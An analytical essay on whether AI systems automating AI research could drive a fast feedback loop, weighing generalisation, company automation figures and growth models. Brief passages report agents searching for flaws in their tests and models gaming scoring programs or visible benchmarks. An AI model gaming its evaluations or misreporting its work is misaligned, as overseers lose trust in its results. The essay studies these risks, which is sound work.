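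Paleka's argument also gives optimists a reason for doubt, because if companies have already been pushing hard on AI research, neglect can't explain slow progress there. The shadow evaluations found poor judgement in a field that the companies care about more than almost any other, which suggests that judgement is difficult to train.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that training inside a company can produce general superintelligence. He argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that for most work the only source is the real world. The internet contains a lot of advice about negotiating or running a company, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing either. He thinks simulations don't solve this, because a model can't check its progress at a task it doesn't yet understand, and because people often discover what customers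 want only by offering them a product.

Reed also doubts that training in one area improves a model much in others. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, in which an engineer spends about a week on each task to fix one weakness in a model. If RLVR generalised broadly, he thinks, companies wouldn't need to fix weaknesses one at a time. Tasks may not always take that much engineering time, since *ML-AutoResearch* produced 555 without an engineer writing any of them. But it doesn't show that such tasks would fix the specific weaknesses that Mechanize's engineers look for.

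Reed's argument is much weaker for AI research itself. He treats coding as an exception because code on the internet is the work itself rather than a description of it. He also notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. An AI company has a constant supply of real research problems, along with the code, the failed runs and the researchers who can explain what went wrong. His argument is mainly about whether automated AI research would lead quickly to superhuman ability in medicine or business, where the company has no such supply.

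One part of it does apply to research. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real code. A model trained to maximise research scores could likewise learn to satisfy the scoring program without doing good research, as agents did when they searched for flaws in their tests. He adds that automated researchers would need to try a new learning algorithm on a varied set of real problems to tell whether it was better.

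*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, covers both sides of the same disagreement. They discuss how well training on games, code and simulations prepares a model for messier work. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought companies might succeed by training a model in two stages. After ten million rounds of practice on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a machine learning engineer, instead of ten million. She suspected that models mainly lacked the ability to notice their own mistakes and to learn from little data, and that fixing this could make them reliable quite suddenly. The prospect worried her, and she thought it would be safer if models needed a lot of data for every job.

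Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected much of the learning to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks, which takes time. He also stressed that people won't let an agent learn by trial and error if its mistakes have serious consequences. But he said he would change his mind if developers built a practical skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in the laboratory. He would also see it as strong evidence if AI companies handed broad decisions to their own systems.

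AI research is an unusual case for both Narayanan and Cotra. A model doing research inside an AI company is already learning in a real organisation, so it meets Narayanan's condition without waiting for outside customers. Most failed experiments waste only computing power, so errors do relatively little harm until the largest training runs. Someone could therefore agree with Narayanan about travel agents and lawyers and still expect models to learn most of AI research quickly. The kind of transfer Cotra described matters more for long projects, where examples are scarce even inside the companies.

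### Coverage against a moving frontier

Whether training can replace far generalisation depends on how quickly companies cover new kinds of research problem compared with how quickly research produces them. In a very simple model, let C be the share of a company's research problems that training has made familiar. Each quarter the company covers a fraction c of the unfamiliar problems, while a fraction m of the familiar ones gives way to new problems that its models have not practised. C then settles where the gains equal the losses:

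c(1 − C) = mC, so C = c ÷ (c + m).

If c is 30% and m is 10%, the familiar share settles at 75%. If m is also 30%, it settles at 50%. Nobody has measured either number. If automation doubles the speed of research, including the work of building training tasks, both c and m double and the familiar share settles at the same level. Faster research therefore raises the familiar share only if the company's task-building speeds up by a larger factor than the change in its problems.

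Some parts of AI research also change faster than others. Debugging and careful comparison change slowly, so training on them should stay useful for years. Findings about what works in the newest models go out of date much faster. Reading about a new method also isn't enough to make it familiar to a model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper within months of its publication, but neither could match its result.

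The compute needed for each attempt also limits how much a model can practise. GPT-5 could attempt a task up to 256 times because each attempt needed only one chip and a limited number of steps. If a single attempt took a thousand chips for a week, 256 attempts would occupy those chips for almost five years. Models should therefore become familiar fastest with short tasks that need little compute and have clear scores. The problems that remain unfamiliar will tend to be the newest and the most compute-intensive to practise on.

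## What AI companies report about research done by their own models

If training teaches models to do familiar kinds of research first, people at AI companies should now be working mostly on the newest problems and on those that take too much computing power for models to practise on. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Models write most of the code and complete a growing share of tasks from start to finish, while people choose the direction and decide which results to trust. But people also still do some quite ordinary work, and neither company's figures show how unfamiliar the tasks were to the models.

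### How Anthropic's index works

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, the figure is for August, and the share in February was below 1%. It comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 US jobs, and Epoch AI wanted something similar but much more detailed for AI research. It listed over sixty tasks and defined six levels of automation:

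| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking something up | The work, much as before |
| AL2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 (collaborates) | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
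| AL5 (autonomous) | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at AL3 or above, and about two-thirds of the work was at AL3. None of the areas measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without people.

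Anthropic used its own models to assign the levels, based on internal records that included Slack messages. It acknowledges that no standard method exists yet and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Epoch AI also calls its own task ratings quite subjective.

The move from AL3 to AL4 is relevant to judgement because a person makes the decisions between steps at AL3, while the model makes most of them at AL4. The rise is therefore some evidence that Claude can now be trusted with more choices within a task. It doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much as it did in February, because many tasks may have been just short of AL4, and a modest improvement would have moved them all to AL4 at once.

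The scale also doesn't measure novelty. Leading the fiftieth attempt to speed up a familiar piece of code would count the same as leading the design of a new training method. The 26% could be almost entirely work that closely resembles Claude's training data, or it could include a good deal that doesn't.

### Why the share of code says little about novelty

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines that went into production. It is probably an underestimate, because the software that attributes lines to Claude misses some. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

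But a count of lines of code is weak evidence of where the ideas came from. A researcher can invent a training method, describe it in a paragraph and have Claude write all of the code. The most important change can also be tiny, like the halved batch size in the autoresearch session. One Anthropic employee says that people currently have the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

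The amount of code isn't a good measure of productivity either. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. This is what we would expect from the case for memorised knowledge, since such fixes are mostly slow, careful work, and a model can get through hundreds of them without losing track of unfamiliar code.

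### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The intern therefore doesn't need any research taste to meet this definition, so most sceptics about far generalisation could accept OpenAI's claim.

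By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices. Willison (2026) noticed that spending rose steeply from late July and guessed that staff had got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, not how much the agents achieve, since an agent that keeps repeating itself without making progress also uses a lot of tokens.

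OpenAI's success rates are more informative. An AI classifier estimated how long a person would need for each task that researchers gave to agents, and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. These interventions ranged from clarifying an instruction to rescuing the agent, and OpenAI doesn't distinguish between them. If most of them supplied missing information, giving agents better access to the company's records might be enough to make them unnecessary. If researchers mostly had to stop agents from pursuing bad ideas, the problem would be much closer to the poor judgement in the shadow evaluations.

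OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, but it probably removes many open-ended tasks, where people disagree about what a good result would be. The published rates therefore apply mainly to work with a fairly clear answer, the kind that suits RLVR.

Even some research tasks with a clear answer are still too hard for AI models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, although experienced researchers can complete them in hours or days. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote the paper. An agent can fail to find a bug because the fault is unlike anything in its training, or because it settles on the wrong explanation too early. The failures would be much more informative about generalisation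 if OpenAI sorted them by cause.

### Whether people keep the unfamiliar work

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of tasks. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with large increases in technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Planning would be a small fraction of the output even if models did all of it, because writing a program takes thousands of tokens and recommending one project over another takes perhaps fifty. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence that models do the routine work and leave unfamiliar work to people.

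The growth in technical help is more surprising, because Owen's interviewees in 2024 described faults in large computing clusters as one of the undocumented problems they faced. OpenAI's staff now report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Fewer researchers attend the sessions where other teams help them with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding its sessions.

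Anthropic describes a similar case in which a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours; Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days. The fault was new, but changing one thing at a time is a very old method. At least some of the work that in 2024 seemed too poorly documented for models to do turned out to need only a familiar method and access to the machines.

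Choosing the next step in an investigation is harder to reduce to a method. Anthropic tested its models on this using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's step better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, which is a few months newer.

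These percentages sound better than they are, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the person had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, where the person's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that both rates apply to Mythos Preview and that a share f of all decisions are detours. The model then makes the better suggestion in

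0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

of cases. This reaches one half only if f is about 0.68, so the model would be the better guide overall only if researchers took a wrong turn at two out of three decisions. It could still be very useful as a second opinion. The improvement from 51% to 64% is also real evidence that judgement can get better from one model to the next, although Anthropic didn't separate familiar investigations from unfamiliar ones.

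People also still do some routine work, such as code review, even though Claude already does part of it. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. The company estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, had it checked every change. People presumably still review code because the tools miss the other two-thirds and because someone has to be accountable for what goes into production. People may also keep deciding whether to launch large training runs, for the sake of accountability, long after models could make those decisions well.

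So the remaining human work is partly judgement and partly trust, and only judgement has much to do with generalisation. Anthropic argues that models' lack of judgement may not delay progress for long. It says that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. An early feedback loop might need only this kind of work, though I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would need more. The argument fairly describes how most researchers spend their time, but it is weaker as an account of what drives progress, because a company still has to decide what to scale up, and Anthropic's own staff say people are better than models at that.

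### Whether research as a whole is faster

If models had already removed the main limits on research, the companies should be making progress much faster. Their evidence of faster progress is weaker than their evidence on coding. In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

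Amdahl's law applies here too. If staff work takes two-thirds of a project's time and waiting for training runs takes the rest, doing the staff work four times as fast makes the whole project only twice as fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. This finding is compatible with a substantial speed-up, but not with one close to the fourfold gain that employees reported for their own work.

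OpenAI is similarly cautious. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then. It expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on code and experiments.

A shortage of ideas doesn't seem to be holding the companies back at the moment. Anthropic's staff come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and within a week Astra's reinforcement learning experiments were using 59% less computing power. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so researchers evidently had plenty of other work to do. The number of experiments doesn't show how good the ideas behind them are, so researchers may still be short of very good ones.

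METR also objects that the risk report's argument overlooks the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI R&D is fully automated. Paleka makes a similar point about acceleration, but METR applies it to a company's own safety case.

### What the companies could record

The published figures come from the companies themselves, and they may not be comparable because companies define success differently. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. It counts a session as a success only if the user didn't have to correct Claude, while OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person intervened.

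Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that would make such reports more useful. Several of them bear on which work people keep and whether research is getting faster:

| Measure | What a company would record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Results from people alone, AI alone and both together on the same research tasks | Whether human help still improves the work |
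| High-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted | Whether models are taking over the choice of direction |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on designing experiments, interpreting results and checking AI output | Which tasks people keep |
| Defects | Errors in AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people reviewed it | Whether people still need to check it |
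| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Whether progress is speeding up, though not why |

The survey on high-stakes decisions would fill the largest gap, because the current figures barely cover how research directions are chosen. The trials would show whether people still contribute anything. However, Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that the test tasks could leak into the training data, as with other benchmarks.

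None of the 14 measures sorts tasks by how new they are to the model. A company could add this to the success rates it already collects:

1. Before an agent starts a task, software searches the model's training data and the company's archive for the most similar earlier work.
2. A researcher who knows the field rates whether the task needs a known method, a new combination of methods or something else, which the search alone can't tell.
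3. The company reports success and intervention rates for familiar and unfamiliar tasks that would take a person about the same time.

Only the companies can rate how novel a task is for their own models, because outsiders don't know what the training data contains. The companies have to rate each task before the agent attempts it, or people will be tempted to call it novel because the agent failed.

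Suppose agents complete 80% of familiar day-long tasks without help and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If the next model completes 90% of the familiar tasks and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, difficulty with unfamiliar problems is fading. If it completes 95% and 42%, models are improving mainly where training has prepared them, and an automation index would rise without showing this. Some people would need to attempt the unfamiliar tasks too, because those tasks may be harder for everyone.

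Outsiders may be able to check figures like these. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own employees'. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider making standardised reports compulsory. Either step would make the numbers easier to trust, but the reports would still need to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar work to help answer the question about generalisation.

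## How much generalisation matters for a near-term feedback loop

Even without separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar work, simple models can show how much it would matter, under different assumptions, if AI struggled with unfamiliar problems. It would matter little while AI only modestly speeds up the work it can do, and much more once AI does that work very quickly.

### What Amdahl's law implies

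The simplest form of Amdahl's law assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly. In the full form, AI takes over a share f of research time and does that work s times as fast, and research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

Suppose AI can do the tasks that take up 80% of a project's time (f = 80%) and does them 10 times as fast as people (s = 10). People still need 20% of the original time and AI needs 8%, so the project takes 28% as long and the speed-up is about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the speed-up above 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. If f is 95% and s is still 10, the speed-up is about 6.9 and the ceiling is 20.

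| Share of research time AI takes over | AI twice as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |

Suppose that AI can automate 80% of research work without far generalisation, and 95% with it. If AI is twice as fast as people at the work it automates, far generalisation raises the overall speed-up only slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9 times. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the speed-up rises from 4.8 to 16.8 times. Generalisation therefore matters more as models get better at everything else.

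Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace when it released Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that companies are still in the part of the table where generalisation matters least, although a company whose models did half the work extremely fast would not double its pace either.

In the 95% case, if people also have to spend 5% of the original project time checking the AI's work, the time they spend doubles and the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 5.1. A company might therefore gain more from a model that reports honestly on its work than from one that can do a few more unfamiliar tasks.

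### Unfamiliar work in every project or every few years

Amdahl's law gives an average speedup, but a feedback loop also depends on when the unfamiliar work comes up. Suppose two companies each have five years of research ahead of them. At both, 80% of that time would go on familiar work that AI can do ten times as fast.

Suppose two companies each have research to do that would take five years without AI. At the first, every project includes some unfamiliar work, such as interpreting a confusing result, and AI makes each project about 3.6 times as fast from the start. At the second, the first four years of work are entirely familiar, and then people have to spend a year finding a new method. AI makes the familiar work ten times as fast, so it takes about five months, but finding the new method still takes a year. Both companies finish in about 17 months, though someone who watched only the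 second company's first few months would conclude that generalisation hardly mattered.

Anthropic's argument that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart describes the second company. The shadow evaluations look more like the first, because the agents made poor decisions in ordinary projects that needed no major invention. Both can be true, since judging experiments and inventing methods are different skills. Poor judgement would slow an early feedback loop from the start, while a lack of invention might not slow it until the familiar improvements ran out.

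### Using up known ideas faster

Familiar improvements will eventually run out unless someone adds new ones. In another hypothetical example, known ideas and their untried combinations could double efficiency three times, so a company could eventually train the same model with an eighth of the computing power. Researchers without AI would use up these ideas in three years, but it would take only one year if AI tripled the pace of research.

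Progress after that depends on new ideas. If nobody has any, the company makes no progress for two years and ends up where it would have been without AI. If people find new ideas worth half a doubling a year, progress continues at half its original pace. If the better models help produce enough new ideas for three doublings a year, progress stays at the tripled pace. Progress accelerates further only if each improvement in the models raises the supply of usable ideas faster than good ideas become harder to find.

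In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from temporary "growth spurts". They define acceleration as self-sustaining when AI makes its own progress accelerate while other inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed. They expect AI to cause growth spurts because it will help more with some parts of training a model than with others.

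Suppose half the cost of training comes from running calculations and half from something AI can't improve. Making the calculations a thousand times cheaper would cut the total cost by only about half. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed.

In another model, by Cunningham and Shetty, research is like picking apples, and AI can reach only up to a certain height. More pickers clear the low branches sooner but don't reach any higher. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an online post about the model, argues that returns to agents' research will diminish as long as they can't do all of AI research. This limit also makes today's experiments less informative, because agents that run out of useful things to try don't show what a more complete system would do.

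Ball describes two possible outcomes of automated research. In one, AI improves much faster but remains the same kind of technology, and in the other, its nature changes. The first outcome, a growth spurt, could still be very important because it could bring several years of ordinary progress within a year. The models it produced might also be able to solve harder research problems, so a spurt could turn into a self-sustaining loop.

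### Returns to research and the assumption of full automation

Most calculations of whether a loop would sustain itself depend on the returns to research effort, r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain that doubling research inputs multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2ʳ, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

Chan, Winter and colleagues derive the condition for acceleration from a standard economic model of innovation. Software quality A improves at the rate

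dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as software improves. If AI does all the research, better software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ ÷ β is above 1.

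Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values well below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research inputs by counting published papers in each field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Their figures based on OpenAI's staff and computing power instead imply an r of about 0.96.

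Chan, Winter and colleagues average the estimates based on papers to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

The timing is even less certain than r. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although the researchers would probably duplicate some of each other's work. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but reaching the tenfold pace then takes about 32 months instead of 17.

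The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes full automation, which is what people disagree about. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts after this automation has happened and sets research labour proportional to the level of software.

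If people still have to do a fifth of the work, and nothing can make up for their limited time, total research effort can't exceed five times what people manage alone. With λ = 1.40, a fivefold effort would initially make progress 5^1.4, or about 9.5, times as fast. But the effort can't grow any further, while each doubling of software quality roughly halves the pace. After just over three doublings, progress is back at its original pace. So even if r is well above 1, the speed-up can be temporary. Estimates of r can't show whether models need to generalise, because they apply to the case where models can already do everything.

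### When people still do part of the research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a company that never fully automates research, although people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress, while improving capability alone means the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

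In this model, people's tasks limit total research effort to

(1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

times what people could do alone. The share of tasks AI can do is α, and σ measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. If nothing can make up for missing human work, σ is 0 and the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law, which is 5 when AI can do 80% of the tasks. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 62.

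The gap between 5 and 62 matters to the case for memorised knowledge at scale, because a company with poor judgement about which experiments to run might compensate by running and analysing many more. If that works even moderately well, Amdahl's law overstates how much the remaining human work limits progress. But the limit of 62 assumes unlimited AI labour, and nobody has measured σ for the tasks within AI research.

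Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate the returns for capability and efficiency, both of which need to exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulated draws from the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. If this is right, whether an intelligence explosion happens probably depends less on whether models can take on more kinds of task than on how quickly they get cheaper to run and better at the tasks they already do.

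However, the capability estimate depends on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none above it. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. A sceptic would object that some tasks are short but unfamiliar, such as recognising in five minutes that a strange result matters. If people still have to do those tasks however long the time horizon gets, the human share of the work stops shrinking and the loop eventually slows down. Tadepalli's result therefore doesn't show that generalisation is a minor obstacle unless unfamiliar tasks follow the same trend as the tasks METR measures.

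### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of today's loop without first assuming full automation. In their model, it sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which they take to be 1 because the efficiency of training and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year.
- The proportional increase in research effort when a model's capabilities rise by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
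- The number of points that the index rises when training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5.

The middle quantity therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

Progress so far seems to fall short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which comes to about 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. The true figure is probably below 9% per point, because the reported gain is probably too high and research also depends on computing power.

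The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If productivity doubled over just the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, and say their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. By one estimate they cite, AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year, counting every stage of development. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so even the average gain would be enough. But inputs may now be growing faster too, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

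The conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself is plausible but imprecise. It agrees with Anthropic's statement that the company has not reached full recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, draws a similar conclusion from published experiments. Systems can keep useful changes, and in limited settings they have become better at producing the next change, but the survey found no evidence that this improvement reliably accelerates.

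Two members of Cunningham's team also discuss their findings in a research note for METR (2026) and list several reasons why an acceleration could fade, including skills that improve only some algorithms and shortages of data and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

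Even if models learn to do most research tasks, other limits could prevent an explosive feedback loop. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, and expects them to automate much of the engineering and basic research. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because friction reduces the gains from each round of self-improvement.

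Agents optimise narrow targets, which is one source of friction. An agent can lower a model's error on held-out text without making it any more useful to users. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and he doesn't expect agents that are good at improving one score to learn this easily. *AutoDataBench* offers some support, since every agent that improved a search model's visible score did worse than random selection on hidden tests.

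He also expects diminishing returns from running many agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Agents could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert thinks they would run into the same problem because copies of similar models suggest similar solutions. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents did converge on a few ideas, but giving each one a different starting direction helped, so companies can reduce this overlap to some extent.

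The third friction is organisational. An agent can make local improvements on a modest budget, but a company won't soon let AI spend billions of dollars on research unless people decide which projects to fund. Lambert thinks this friction alone would slow progress only a little. Better generalisation wouldn't remove it, even if models could judge projects as well as people do.

His final argument returns to generalisation. He expects AI to make the industry extremely good at improving existing methods, but worries that it won't produce the new paradigms needed for abilities such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. So he partly agrees with the sceptics, although most of the frictions he describes would slow progress even if the sceptics were wrong.

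Those who expect a fast takeoff can accept much of this and still reply that early automation only has to speed up the remaining human research. Suppose people working without AI would need five more years to develop systems that automate all of AI research. If automated engineering made their work 3.6 times as fast, they would need about 17 months. Friction would then delay the loop without preventing it. This reply assumes the speed-up applies to the research that is still missing, and Lambert worries that it won't.

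His overall forecast also rests more on experience than on measurement. He recalls that people were very excited during his doctorate about AutoML, which automated the search for model designs and settings, but it never changed his job. Agents that write code and read the literature can already do far more than AutoML could, so its history is weak evidence about their effect. His point about combining many improvements in one model is stronger, because a benchmark with a single score hardly tests it.

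### Computing power and training time

Large numbers of AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill adjust for this by assuming that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input and stays fixed while AI labour grows. Their formula then multiplies r by one-third, which reduces 1.9 to about 0.6 and 1.2 to 0.4. On these assumptions, the loop fizzles out even after full automation, however well the models generalise.

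A lot depends on whether more labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on AI companies. Their results range from labour not replacing computing power at all to replacing it easily. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain that the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. If researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments, computing power is much less of an obstacle.

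Even if there is a firm limit on how fast software can progress, it might accelerate a lot first. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which labour and computing power substitute fairly poorly for each other. In this formula, unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast (2⁵ = 32 if the two inputs have equal weight). Someone worried about the next few years might care more about whether progress reaches that pace than about whether it can keep accelerating forever.

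However, the formula treats all computing power alike, and a company may be unable to run experiments near the size of its largest models. This matters because some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if training compute keeps up with them, so thousands of brilliant new algorithms would make no difference if training compute stopped growing. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers have found so many algorithms that depend on scale because they expected computing power to keep growing, and might look for different ones if it were fixed.

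Training runs also take time, and the largest can last three months or more. Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months training its next model. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9, which is about three times as fast. Even if the research took no time, the training would still take three months, so the cycle could be at most four times as fast.

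Companies can avoid some of this delay by training an existing model further, which takes less time than starting again. More efficient methods could also shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. Each new model might be a bigger improvement than the last, so fewer cycles would be needed. Chan, Winter and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much time these workarounds can save.

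Better generalisation could ease these limits indirectly. A researcher who learns more from each experiment needs fewer of them, and a model that predicted large-scale results from small tests would save a great deal of computing power. Efficient learning could become more valuable as experiments become the bottleneck. The sceptics make the same point about learning from a few expensive experiments, but here lacking that ability slows the loop instead of stopping it.

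### How a narrow loop might produce better learners

AI systems that generalise poorly might still help develop ones that generalise better. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that is good only at improving benchmark scores but might, in doing so, discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and updates the model's parameters during use. A company could encourage this by scoring agents on how quickly the models they train learn unfamiliar tasks. Models built with such an algorithm could take over work that people had kept. If AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people, raising that share from 80% to 95% would almost double the overall speed-up, from 3.6 to 6.9 times.

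The success of test-time training on ARC puzzles suggests that adapting to a new problem is partly a matter of engineering. Agents can try variations of such methods without needing a new theory of intelligence.

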